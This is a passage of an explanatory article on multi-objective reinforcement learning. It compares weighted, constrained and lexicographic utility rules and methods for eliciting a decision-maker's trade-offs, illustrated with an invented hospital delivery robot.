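# Eliciting thresholds and priority orders from human decision-makers in multi-objective reinforcement learning

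## Objectives, trade-offs and why a person has to be asked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes a long series of decisions such as how to move a robot, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward over time. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward for each such step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. When there is only one kind of reward, training aims to find the policy with the highest average total reward.

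Most real tasks have more than one objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir. Its operators want hydroelectric power, water for farms and a low risk of flooding, and improving one often worsens another. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each objective its own reward, but it doesn't settle how much of one to give up for another. That has to come from a decision-maker, the person or body whose judgment about trade-offs the agent should follow. Where some objectives are safety requirements, this judgment may take the form of a threshold ("three is acceptable, four is not") or a ranking ("safety first"), and the decision-maker may never have put either into words.

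### Value vectors and the Pareto front

A multi-objective Markov decision process is a list ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, R⟩ that differs from the single-objective kind only in its reward function, R. S and A are the sets of states and actions, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and μ gives the probability of each starting state. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) shrinks rewards that arrive later. At each step, R returns a list of n rewards instead of a single reward, one per objective, with n at least 2.

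Adding up those lists over time, and averaging over chance, gives the policy's value vector:

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the list of rewards at step t, and E is the average. V(π) is a list of n numbers, one for each objective, so one policy can be better than another on some objectives and worse on others. A policy π′ dominates π if it is at least as good on every objective (Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π) for every i) and strictly better on at least one (Vᵢ(π′) > Vᵢ(π) for some i). The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front.

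Choosing a dominated policy means giving up value on at least one objective without gaining on any other, so it makes sense to choose from the front. But the front only narrows the options. Röpke (2026) remarks in the doctoral thesis *Thinking in Trade-Offs* that sets of this kind "do not prescribe a single outcome". Choosing one policy requires a utility function u, which maps a value vector to a single number expressing how much the decision-maker likes it. With u, any two policies can be compared as they would be with a single reward. But u describes the preferences of a person or an institution, so the agent cannot learn it from the environment, however long it spends there.

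### A delivery robot with five policies

Take an invented case. A hospital has a robot that carries medicines and samples between wards. It should not bump into people, it should not stand in the corridors that emergency teams use, and it should deliver as much as it can. Training has produced five candidate policies:

| Policy | Contacts with people per 1,000 trips | Minutes per day blocking emergency corridors | Deliveries per day |
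|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| P2 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| P3 | 3 | 11.5 | 90 |
| P4 | 4 | 10 | 110 |
| P5 | 6 | 4 | 115 |

Fewer contacts, fewer blocked minutes and more deliveries are better. The robot makes the same number of trips a day under all five policies, and what varies is how many of them end in a delivery. (Strictly, the first two numbers should enter the value vector with a minus sign so that more is always better, which makes P2 worth (−2, −12, 80). The plain counts are easier to read.)

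Each policy in the table has more contacts than the one above it, but also fewer blocked minutes and more deliveries. No policy therefore dominates another, and all five stay on the shortlist. Moving from P2 to P4 gives thirty more deliveries a day and two fewer blocked minutes, but two more contacts per 1,000 trips. The hospital has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Longer training might improve the policies or sharpen the estimates, but the hospital would still face a choice of this sort.

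In practice, engineers often make the trade-off implicitly. They attach a penalty to each contact and a bonus to each delivery, train the agent, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineers see only the policies their few guesses produce, and may miss a much better one. The effect of changing the numbers is also hard to predict, since doubling the reward for a power plant's output need not double the output. A single total also does little to explain the agent's behaviour afterwards. Asked why it broke a vase, such an agent could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then say whether the agent misjudged the risk or misjudged what the owner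 cares about. Their main objection is that important trade-offs belong to the hospital or the government, but reward tuning leaves them to whoever writes the code.

### Before training, after it or during it

The hospital can answer at any of three points. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes these as the main cases in the field.

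Asking before training takes the least computing time, because the agent then has to learn only one policy. But the hospital must commit without knowing what is attainable. It might ask for at most 2 contacts and at most 10 blocked minutes, when none of the five policies meets both limits.

If the question comes after training, the hospital picks a row from the table, knowing what each option gives up. The agent must learn a whole set of policies, which can be very large, and infinite if policies may randomise, so people need help searching it. But a stored set lets the hospital change its mind without retraining. Looking at results can also show that the list of objectives was wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller with one objective for pollution across a district. A map of the results shows high levels around a school, so the planners split the objective in two.

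Asking during training falls between these. In Q-steering, which Hayes and colleagues review, the user names a target value vector, and the agent learns a mixture of policies whose average comes as close to it as possible. The user can look at what the component policies achieve and move the target.

For one robot in one building, pointing to a row may be enough, and the hospital may not need to state its preferences. But pointing doesn't record the reasons for the choice, so somebody has to point again when a new wing opens and the table changes. A rule of choice avoids this because it also applies to policies that nobody has trained yet.

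### Weights, limits and a priority order

Three such rules dominate the literature on safety and multiple objectives. Each asks the decision-maker for different numbers.

A weighted utility function is a sum, u(V) = w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ, whose weights act as fixed exchange rates between objectives. If the robot gains 1 point per delivery and loses 1 per blocked minute and 10 per contact, P4 scores 110 − 10 − 40 = 60, ahead of P5 with 51, P3 with 48.5, P2 with 48 and P1 with 20. The best policy changes with the penalty per contact. It is P5 below 5.5 points, P4 from 5.5 to 16, P2 from 16 to 38, and P1 above 38.

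Current methods still commonly rely on weights, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents, largely because they are convenient. One can add up the weighted rewards at every step and give the sum to any ordinary single-objective algorithm. A weighted sum also fits some problems well, such as those where every objective has a price. Tercan and Prabhu point out that most problems instead have objectives in different units, such as money, time and carbon emissions.

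In a constrained Markov decision process, the controller minimises one cost while keeping the others within fixed bounds (Altman, 1999, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*). In the notation of *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task is to maximise Jʳ(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ d, where Jʳ is the expected total reward, Jᶜ the expected total cost and d the limit. For the robot, this might mean maximising deliveries with at most 3 contacts and 12 blocked minutes. P2 and P3 meet both limits, and P3 is chosen because it makes more deliveries. With a contact limit of 4, P4 would be chosen instead. A policy gets no credit for being safer than the limits require, and extra deliveries cannot make up for exceeding a limit.

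The limits can conflict. With at most 2 contacts and at most 10 blocked minutes, no row qualifies, so the rule gives no answer. *LPPG-RL* (2025) cites this infeasibility as a reason to rank the requirements by priority.

A priority order alone is too coarse for the robot. If contacts come first and every contact counts, P1 wins despite its 30 blocked minutes, because no two policies tie on contacts and so blocked minutes are never compared. The remedy is to clip each objective at a saturation level, beyond which further improvement no longer counts. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) brought this idea into reinforcement learning with the story of Leibniz's ass, which stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, somebody may steal from the other. Being greedy, it stays put to guard both and starves. The paper's solution counts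 food only up to the amount needed to keep the ass alive. All policies that reach this amount tie on food, and among them the ass prefers the one that loses the fewest plates.

Tercan and Prabhu formalize the rule by replacing each Vᵢ except the last with min(Vᵢ, τᵢ), where τᵢ is the saturation level of objective i. They then compare the resulting values in order of importance, and the first objective on which these differ decides the ranking. For the robot, a saturation level of 3 contacts means τ₁ = −3, so the values −1, −2 and −3 all become −3, while −4 and −6 stay the same.

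Now put contacts first and blocked minutes second, with every blocked minute counting:

- If contacts saturate at 2, P1 and P2 tie, and P2 wins with 12 blocked minutes against 30.
- If they saturate at 3, P3 joins the tie and wins with 11.5.
- If they saturate at 4, P4 joins as well and wins with 10.

One contact more or less in the hospital's answer changes the policy each time. (Other kinds of threshold exist, such as a slack, which says how far an objective may fall below its best attainable value.)

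Tercan and Prabhu observe that when some policy can meet every level at once, the order makes no difference and a constrained process is enough. The order matters when no policy can, as with the earlier levels of 2 contacts and 10 blocked minutes. If contacts come first, P1 and P2 tie and P2 wins on blocked minutes. If blocked minutes come first, P4 and P5 tie at 10 or below and P4 wins on contacts. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose an ordered rule for self-driving cars so that a car satisfies all its constraints if it can, and otherwise the more important ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, also use driving to motivate an order, with collision avoidance first, then traffic regulations, then fuel and comfort.

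Training an agent to follow the rule is harder than applying it to a finished table. Most standard algorithms use the Bellman equation to work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, and this equation fails for clipped and ordered objectives. Tercan and Prabhu found that the usual adaptations of Q-learning, a common algorithm of this type, perform poorly on many problems, and they propose a method that adjusts the policy directly. This difficulty is one reason engineers use weights even when a client has asked for a priority order.

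### Why no weights select P3

P3 wins under the limits of 3 contacts and 12 blocked minutes, and also under the priority order with contacts saturating at 3, but no choice of weights makes it win.

Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and runs P2 on heads and P4 on tails. On average it has 3 contacts per 1,000 trips, 11 blocked minutes and 95 deliveries. That is the same number of contacts as P3, with half a blocked minute less and five more deliveries. Under any weights that give some credit for blocked minutes or deliveries, the mix scores higher than P3. The mix's score is the average of the scores of P2 and P4, so at least one of them must also score higher than P3. If the weights count only contacts, P1 scores highest. No choice of weights therefore ranks P3 first.

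Röpke gives a smaller example with traffic signals. One setting gives 10 minutes of delay and a safety score of 9, another gives 8 minutes and a score of 7, and an even mix of the two gives 9 minutes and a score of 8. A third setting, with 9 minutes and a score of 7.5, is on the Pareto front because neither of the other two dominates it, but no weights make it the best choice. Policies like this lie in a dent in the front, behind the straight line that joins their neighbours.

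Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that positive weights can reach every policy on the Pareto front if policies may randomise, but that some may be unreachable with any weights if policies must be deterministic. When policies may randomise, the attainable value vectors form a convex shape with flat sides. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same weakness in experiments. A learner that tried 11 settings of the weights failed to recover the front, while Pareto Q-learning, which stores undominated value vectors directly, found most of it.

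The hospital also has to be asked whether it accepts choosing between policies at random. Running the mix will often be right, since it beats P3. For the robot, with limits of 3 contacts and 12 blocked minutes, no combination of the five policies does better than the even mix. Randomising is normal in constrained problems, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints there is an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than a non-randomised one. But the mix keeps to 3 contacts only on average, because on about half of all days the robot runs P4, with 4 contacts. A hospital that judges each day separately has a good reason to refuse, much as patients in an example from Hayes and colleagues would probably object if a doctor picked their medicine at random.

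Even a hospital that likes the mix cannot specify it with weights. At 16 points per contact, P2, P4 and every mixture of them score 36. Qiu and colleagues count this as a loss of control, because a single setting of the weights covers a whole stretch of the front without selecting a point on it.

An engineer also cannot imitate a limit of 3 contacts by raising the penalty. Below 16 points per contact, the robot runs P4 or P5 and breaks the limit, and above 16 it switches to P2 or P1 and gives up deliveries that the limit would have allowed. A penalty that starts only above the limit comes closer, but it is no longer a fixed exchange rate, and according to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem exactly only as their strength goes to infinity.

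A utility function with a different shape can select P3. Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best attainable value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and scores the policy by the largest result, so lower scores are better. The best values in the robot's table are 1 contact, 4 blocked minutes and 115 deliveries. With weights of 12, 3 and 1, P3's weighted shortfalls are 24, 22.5 and 25. Its score is therefore 25, and the next best policy is P2 with 35.

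### The form of the rule is part of the answer

Suppose the hospital has a limit of 3 contacts and will not randomize between policies, so it wants P3. A system that assumes weights could ask it a thousand questions and fit the answers as closely as weights allow, but it would still recommend one of the other four policies, because no set of weights makes P3 the best choice.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose the hospital would accept one more contact for ten more deliveries, and one more blocked minute for one more delivery, anywhere in the table. Its best policy is then P4, with 60 points. If the questionnaire has a box for "acceptable number of contacts", somebody will fill it in, perhaps with 3. The priority order then selects P3, which is worth 48.5 points under the hospital's own trade-offs.

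The hospital has to supply the form of the rule as well as its numbers, and some questions can test the form directly. One is whether any number of extra deliveries would justify a fourth contact. A firm no rules out weights, because with any fixed positive weight on deliveries, enough extra deliveries would outweigh the contact. Another is whether going from 3 contacts to 2 is worth giving up even one delivery. A hospital that says yes has not reached its saturation level at 3, even if it gave 3 as its threshold.

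## Learning a utility function from a person's comparisons

Few people can write down their utility function, but most can say which of two outcomes they prefer. The hospital may not know how many deliveries a contact is worth and still be sure that it prefers P2 to P4. Methods for learning a utility function use such comparisons. A program shows the decision-maker two or more options from the Pareto front, records the answer, updates a model of the utility function, and uses the model to choose the next question. When the decision-maker is satisfied or the questions run out, the program recommends the option with the highest estimated utility.

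According to Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, people find it easier to say that they prefer film A to film B than to give each film a score, and their comparisons are more stable over time. They write that people find it unnatural to say that they like a film "0.4 much", and that scores drift with mood, which may depend on something as trivial as the weather.

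### What one answer does to the weights

The simplest model of utility is a set of fixed weights. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so let a contact cost 1, a blocked minute cost a, and a delivery cost −b (a gain of b), with neither a nor b below zero. A policy with c contacts, m blocked minutes and d deliveries then costs c + am − bd in total, and the best policy is the cheapest. Suppose the hospital prefers P2 to P4. Then

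2 + 12a − 80b < 4 + 10a − 110b,

which simplifies to a + 15b < 1. This one answer rules out every pair (a, b) for which a + 15b is 1 or more. Moving from P2 to P4 would save two blocked minutes and add thirty deliveries, and the hospital has said that these gains are not worth two contacts. The weights used earlier, 10 points per contact and 1 each per blocked minute and delivery, correspond to a = b = 0.1. They give 1.6, so they are out.

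The surviving pairs form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1/15). P4 can no longer be the best policy, but P1, P2 and P5 still can. P5 remains possible, despite having even more contacts than P4, because the hospital may care a great deal about its emergency corridors. With a = 0.8 and b = 0, for example, it puts P2 at 11.6, P4 at 12 and P5 at 9.2, so it prefers P2 to P4, and P5 to both.

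Some questions are no longer worth asking. The answer to "P2 or P3?" is already known, because P2 beats P3 whenever a + 20b is below 2, which is true everywhere in the triangle. "P2 or P1?" is a little better, but P1 wins in only about 4% of the triangle's area. P5 beats P2 in about 35% of it, so if all the surviving pairs are equally likely, "P2 or P5?" is the best next question. If the hospital picks P2 again, only P1 is left to check.

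This way of cutting down the possible weights assumes that people never make mistakes. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) contrasts such "polyhedral" methods with Bayesian ones, which take more computing but allow for errors. A Bayesian method keeps every pair of weights and adjusts how likely each one is. If the hospital answers wrongly one time in ten, "P2 over P4" multiplies the odds that the right pair is inside the triangle by nine. Later answers can undo that. In *Interactively Learning the User’s Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) take a large sample of candidate weights and adjust the likelihood of each after every answer, but the sample has to grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

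Allowing for mistakes can also hide that weights are the wrong model. For example, the hospital with limits of 3 contacts and 12 blocked minutes will not randomise. It prefers P2 to P4 because P4 breaks the contact limit, and P3 to P2 because both meet the limits and P3 makes more deliveries. The second answer requires a + 20b > 2, which no pair in the triangle satisfies. A program that takes answers at face value would find no weights left, while one that allows for errors would treat one of the two sincere answers as a mistake and continue. Two questions are therefore enough to show that the rule has the wrong form, but only if someone checks whether the answers conflict.

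*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* cites psychological research on decision-making in support of weighted linear models. These models also need far fewer answers than flexible ones. The method in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) describes each user by an unknown list of weights and assumes that the program also observes a numerical utility after each choice.

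### The Gaussian-process method

Zintgraf and colleagues dropped the assumption of weights, and several later methods follow their design. They model the utility function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. For any value vector, it supplies a best estimate of the utility and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A formula called the kernel controls how far each answer carries over to similar options. A common choice, which Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, also use, is

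k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2φ).

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two value vectors, and φ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. The hospital's answers about P2 shift the estimate for P3, which has similar values, more than the estimate for P5.

The program needs a starting guess before anyone answers a question. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest a weighted sum with equal weights, on the grounds that more of each objective is always better. If each column of the robot's table is scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), equal weights give scores of 0.69 for P4, 0.67 for P5, 0.62 for both P2 and P3, and 0.33 for P1. The program would initially rank P4 first, even for a hospital that considers four contacts unacceptable. This is a reason to drop the starting guess once answers come in.

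The program then shows two options, and the person picks one. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that people have a true utility for each option but perceive it with some random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two utilities are equal, the person picks x half the time. If x leads by σ, the figure is 76%, and if it leads by 3σ, 98%. Most reinforcement learning from comparisons uses the similar Bradley-Terry model, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. It replaces Φ with a logistic curve, so that the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))). Under either model, people make most of their errors on close calls.

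After each answer, the program adds two virtual comparisons that the person never sees. One compares the newly shown option with an imaginary option that has the best value on every objective, and the other compares it with one that has the worst value on every objective. For the robot, the best option has 1 contact, 4 blocked minutes and 115 deliveries, and the worst has 6 contacts, 30 blocked minutes and 60 deliveries. P4 is clearly worse than the first and better than the second, so the program can add both results without asking the hospital. They help because the model doesn't assume that fewer contacts are better and has to learn this from the data.

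The program then uses Bayes' rule to combine all the comparisons, real and virtual, into an updated estimate for each option. The exact result has no convenient formula, so the program approximates it.

To choose the next option to show, the program calculates the expected improvement of each candidate:

EI(v) = E[max(0, u(v) − u*)],

where u* is the estimated utility of the current favourite. The formula counts the chance that v turns out better, and by how much, and ignores the cases where it turns out worse. Suppose P2 is the favourite, at 0.60. The model puts P3 at 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and P5 at 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.30. P3 looks better than P5, but its expected improvement is only 0.004, against 0.059 for P5. The program asks about P5, because P3, even if it beats P2, would probably do so only by a little, while P5 might be much better.

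Zintgraf and colleagues restrict the questions to attainable options. An unattainable option could raise false hopes, and time spent on it is time lost.

The kernel implicitly assumes that utility is smooth, which matters for safety requirements. Roijers and colleagues say they expect no sudden large jumps in utility when the value vector changes slightly, but a limit creates such a jump. If the hospital accepts 3 contacts and refuses anything above that, its utility drops sharply just past 3. The model can learn that P4 is bad and P3 is good, but it will draw a slope between them, so a new policy with 3.2 contacts could look acceptable.

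### Pairs, rankings and clusters

Zintgraf and colleagues compared several ways of asking people for their preferences. In pairwise questions, the person chooses between two options, then compares the one they preferred with a new option. In ranking, they keep a sorted list and add each new option in its place. In clustering, they pick a single best option and sort the rest into groups, such as good and bad.

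The types of answer differ in how much information they give the model. Suppose the hospital sees all five policies, starting with P2, and likes P2 best. With pairwise questions, it gives four answers, each preferring P2 to one of the other policies, so the model learns nothing about how those four compare. Ranking also yields four comparisons, between neighbours in the final list, but these determine the whole order. Clustering the policies into one best, two good and two bad yields six comparisons, two between the best and the good and four between the good and the bad.

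In simulations with five objectives, ranking generally did best and pairwise questions did worst, especially when the simulated users made large errors, though ranking then had no significant lead over clustering. In the same simulations, starting with a guess of equal weights helped at first, but keeping that guess throughout eventually gave worse results than not using it. The best combination dropped the equal weights after five questions and kept the virtual comparisons to the end.

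Each of these simulated users had a utility function that summed one curve per objective. Some curves were smooth polynomials, and others looked like staircases, which come fairly close to a threshold. No user had a strict priority order, so the simulations are little guide to a hospital that puts contacts first.

Zintgraf and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The participants chose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Each read a description of an invented person's tastes and answered on that person's behalf, for one minute per type of question. Because the researchers had written the invented person's utility function, they could calculate how good each chosen job was for that person.

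Participants answered an average of about 15 pairwise questions in the minute, compared with 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. All three types led to similar utility. The simulations measured effort by the number of questions, but ranking questions take longer to answer, so much of ranking's advantage may disappear when time is limited.

Participants most often felt that the program understood them when it asked pairwise questions, and they rated ranking as too much effort slightly more often. Yet when asked which type they would want in a real tool, they most often put ranking first, and clustering came last. Zintgraf and colleagues had expected clustering to be the favourite. They suspect that people like ranking because it gives them more control and lets them compare each option with earlier ones.

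### Two traffic experts in Amsterdam

The same researchers worked with the city of Amsterdam to try the method on a real problem. Traffic-simulation software tested 256 signal settings in one of the city's busiest areas, with ten runs per setting over two hours of rush hour. Eleven objectives measured delays and queues by direction and type of road user. After the researchers removed the dominated settings, 75 remained. Two of the city's experts then searched these by answering both pairwise and ranking questions until they were satisfied.

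| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the tests | Pairwise, then ranking | Ranking, then pairwise |
| Pairwise questions | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |
| Preferred type | Ranking | Ranking |

Both experts ended up with the same setting under ranking and with different ones under pairwise questions. They may have agreed by luck, which is more likely if a few of the 75 settings are plainly good. The software may also have steered them, because it starts everyone from the same guess and may have shown both experts many of the same settings. Nobody knows either expert's true utility function, so we can't tell whether ranking found the best setting for them.

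The trial shows that people who know their field can work through 75 candidates with eleven objectives in a few minutes and reach one they are willing to accept. Each expert took longer on whichever test came first, so comparing speeds without accounting for order would be misleading. Both experts chose the same setting under ranking but different ones under pairwise questions, so at least one chose differently between the two tests. Larger trials would be needed to show how common this is and whether an expert would also choose differently when asked the same way twice.

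### Asking while the agent is still learning

In Amsterdam, the candidate policies were ready before the questions began, but often they are not. An agent that already knows something about the person's preferences can then avoid spending time on policies the person would never choose.

Interactive Thompson sampling learns a utility function from a person's comparisons in a multi-armed bandit, a simplified problem where the agent repeatedly picks one of a fixed set of actions and each try gives a noisy result on every objective. Thompson sampling is a standard way to handle this uncertainty. The agent draws a random guess from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true, so it keeps trying actions that might still turn out to be best. The interactive version also draws guesses about the user's weights for the objectives.

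Its successor, Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling or GUTS, comes from Roijers and colleagues and replaces the weights with a Gaussian process. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a plausible average result for every action, and discard the dominated actions.
2. Draw two plausible utility functions, and find the best action under each.
3. If these actions differ, and the data so far show that their results differ too, ask the user to compare them.
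4. Take the action that is best under the first function, and record the result.

A question is useful when one utility function favours P2 and the other favours P5, because the answer could change what the robot does. No question is needed if both favour P2. The test in step 3 prevents early questions about differences that are only noise. Questions become rarer as the two functions come to agree.

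Roijers and colleagues built a problem to show why the form of the utility function matters. Two of its actions score (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) on two objectives, and a third scores (0.4, 0.4). The simulated user multiplies the two scores and so prefers the third action, but, as with P3, no weighted sum of the scores selects it. Interactive Thompson sampling kept losing utility at a steady rate, while GUTS learned to choose the third action.

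In random problems with 20 actions and two objectives, GUTS lost only 5.8% more utility over 1,500 tries than a learner that knew the user's utility function from the start. To simulate a busy user, the researchers made GUTS wait 20 tries between questions. This cut the number of questions by more than half, but the extra loss was 38.8% over 500 tries. Errors of up to about 10% of the best option's utility made little difference, but at 20%, a run of wrong answers could send GUTS back to poor actions.

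All of this loss happens while the agent is working. For a delivery robot in a real hospital, some of that loss would be contact with people, so even a small percentage loss may be too much.

Reymond and colleagues study when an agent should ask questions. Their agent has one budget for trying actions and another for asking questions. If it asks too early, it knows little about the options in the question, and if it asks too late, the answer can no longer guide its search. Before each step, the agent simulates many possible futures, some starting with a question and others with an action, and picks the step that most often leads to the right final recommendation. This method found the best option significantly more often than asking at fixed intervals.

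A bandit leaves out the many different states that a robot's policy must handle. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Guo, 2024) extends the loop to full reinforcement learning. The program first trains a few policies under evenly spread weights, without asking the person anything. In early trials, questions at this stage didn't help, because the policies were still so poor that comparing them could mislead the person. After this stage, the program alternates between asking one question and training further.

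To choose the question, it scores each policy π by

I(π) = μ(π) + α√(σ(π) · n/n_π),

where μ and σ are the estimated utility and its uncertainty, n is the number of questions so far, n_π is how many of them involved π, and α sets how much uncertainty counts. The two policies with the highest scores go to the person, who can prefer either or call them equal. A Gaussian process learns from the answer, and the program moves the training weights towards those behind the most promising policies. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), a promising policy at (0.8, 0.2) and a step of one half, the next policy trains under (0.65, 0.35).

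Li and Guo tested this on seven simulated robot-control tasks and a power-grid problem, with 40 questions each. The method came at least as close to the simulated person's ideal as three methods that ignore preferences, though often by a small margin. But the simulated person usually cared only about maximizing one objective, which is about the easiest preference to learn. A further test used a softer preference, such as 70% for one objective and 30% for the other.

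The Gaussian process could learn that the hospital likes policies such as P3, but the training step uses weights, so it would never produce P3. Li and Guo found similar results with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which can reach such policies, and explain that none of their test problems had a dent.

### Giving the person the weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the objectives themselves are hard to measure, whereas in the methods above the agent can measure each objective and has to learn how the person trades them off. Their "teacher" sees two short stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights.

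A question about the robot might read, "If contacts count for 60%, blocked corridors for 30% and deliveries for 10%, which of these two recordings is better?" The program learns a reward for each objective from many answers to such questions, using the Bradley-Terry model with the weighted total as the utility. It then trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so a hospital could change them later without retraining.

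The questions are easy when one objective has all the weight, since the person only has to say which recording has fewer contacts. Mu and colleagues prove that such single-objective judgments are enough in principle to recover the whole Pareto front, including its non-convex parts. With mixed weights, the person has to imagine somebody else's priorities and apply them in the right proportions. Mu and colleagues assume that the teacher can do this for any pair of recordings and any weights, never changes an answer, and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They acknowledge that these assumptions may fail in practice.

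In the experiments, a script answered the questions in place of a person. It calculated the weighted total from the true rewards and never made a mistake. Each round covered 300 pairs under 10 sets of weights, which required 3,000 answers. A person working at the speed of the participants who compared job offers would need 200 minutes per round. With the script's answers, the method matched or beat a learner that had the true rewards on most tasks, including simulated highway driving. These results show that the method can learn from error-free answers, but the experiments did not test whether people can provide them.

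Drago and colleagues point out that supplying the weights reduces the task to a single objective. Mu's method can produce a suitable policy for any weights, but somebody still has to find out which weights the hospital wants.

### How often real people have answered

The methods differ in what they expect of the decision-maker, and most have met only simulated ones.

| Method | Assumed utility | What the person must do | Who answered in the tests |
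|---|---|---|---|
| Zintgraf and colleagues | Smooth, better with more of each objective | Compare, rank or group options | Simulated users, 50 online participants, 2 traffic experts |
| Interactive Thompson sampling | Weighted sum | Compare estimated results during learning | Simulated users |
| Roijers and colleagues | Smooth, better with more of each objective | The same, with only moderate errors | Simulated users |
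| Li and Guo | Smooth | Understand all the numbers and keep the same preferences throughout | Simulated users |
| Mu and colleagues | Weighted sum, weights supplied | Judge any pair under any weights without contradiction | A script |

In all of these tests, only the two experts in Amsterdam answered from their own judgment. Even the 50 online participants answered according to preferences the researchers had assigned them. Li and Guo themselves doubt that people fully understand what such a program shows them when there are more than three objectives.

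Studies from 2025 include more people, but the participants don't always judge by their own preferences. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared a tool for judging groups of robot behaviours with ordinary pairwise questions. Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes on each tool. Robots trained on their group judgments earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairwise questions, a gain of about 61%. This is better evidence for showing several options at once than the job-offer study, where the question types performed about equally. But the participants were specialists, and the researchers told them what to look for, including a tiebreaker for robots that were roughly equal on the main measure. The result is therefore much better evidence of how efficiently people can communicate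 a given goal than of how they work out their own.

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) let people respond by moving a target or a limit instead of choosing between options. They tested the method on radiotherapy plans for three real patients and in a user study where people chose AI-generated images for magazine covers. They report significant gains in efficiency and in people's confidence that they had not missed a better option. That confidence matters to a hospital that must defend its choice, but it doesn't show that the choice was right.

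*Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025) checks this more directly. Its participants arranged the elements of a computer interface, first however they liked and then after an explanation of the objectives. The researchers measured the distance between the elements that people had moved and the nearest candidate on the Pareto front. A large distance would mean that none of the candidates matched what people wanted, which comparisons between those candidates cannot reveal. The method can learn only about objectives that somebody has defined. If the hospital's patients mainly object to the robot's noise at night, comparing rows of contacts, blocked minutes and deliveries will not reveal it.

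In a newer approach, *ParetoChat* (2026), a language model translates a user's requests in ordinary language into commands for an optimisation program, which calculates the options. In a trial on assigning orders to couriers, the user could ask for solutions "between" or "around" earlier ones. But when the user repeatedly asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, the system at first turned the request into a weighted sum. It gave the intended result only after the user asked for lexicographic optimisation by name, a term few hospital managers would know.

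## What the person compares

Each row in the hospital's table shows averages, and robots that behave differently can have the same averages. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips a week, so that P2 averages 2 contacts a week. One robot with this average could have 2 contacts every week, while another could have none in nine weeks out of ten and 20 in the tenth. If the two also match on blocked minutes and deliveries, they look identical in a question that shows only averages. But a hospital with a limit of 5 contacts in any week would accept the first robot and object to the second.

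People can have preferences about a single run of the agent (here, one week), about the average over many runs, or about the whole distribution, meaning every kind of run a policy can produce and how often each occurs. Asking about one of these may reveal little about the others.

### Averaging before or after applying the utility function

Let G be the list of totals from one run. G varies by chance, and its average E[G] is the value vector. A utility function u can score a policy in two ways:

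- Utility of the average: u(E[G])
- Average of the utility: E[u(G)]

Suppose the hospital's utility u is 1 for a week with at most 5 contacts and 0 for any other week. Both robots average 2 contacts a week, so the utility of the average is u(2) = 1 for both. Researchers call this criterion scalarised expected returns (SER). The average of the utility, called expected scalarised returns (ESR), is 1 for the steady robot and 0.9 for the erratic one, because the erratic robot breaks the limit in a tenth of its weeks.

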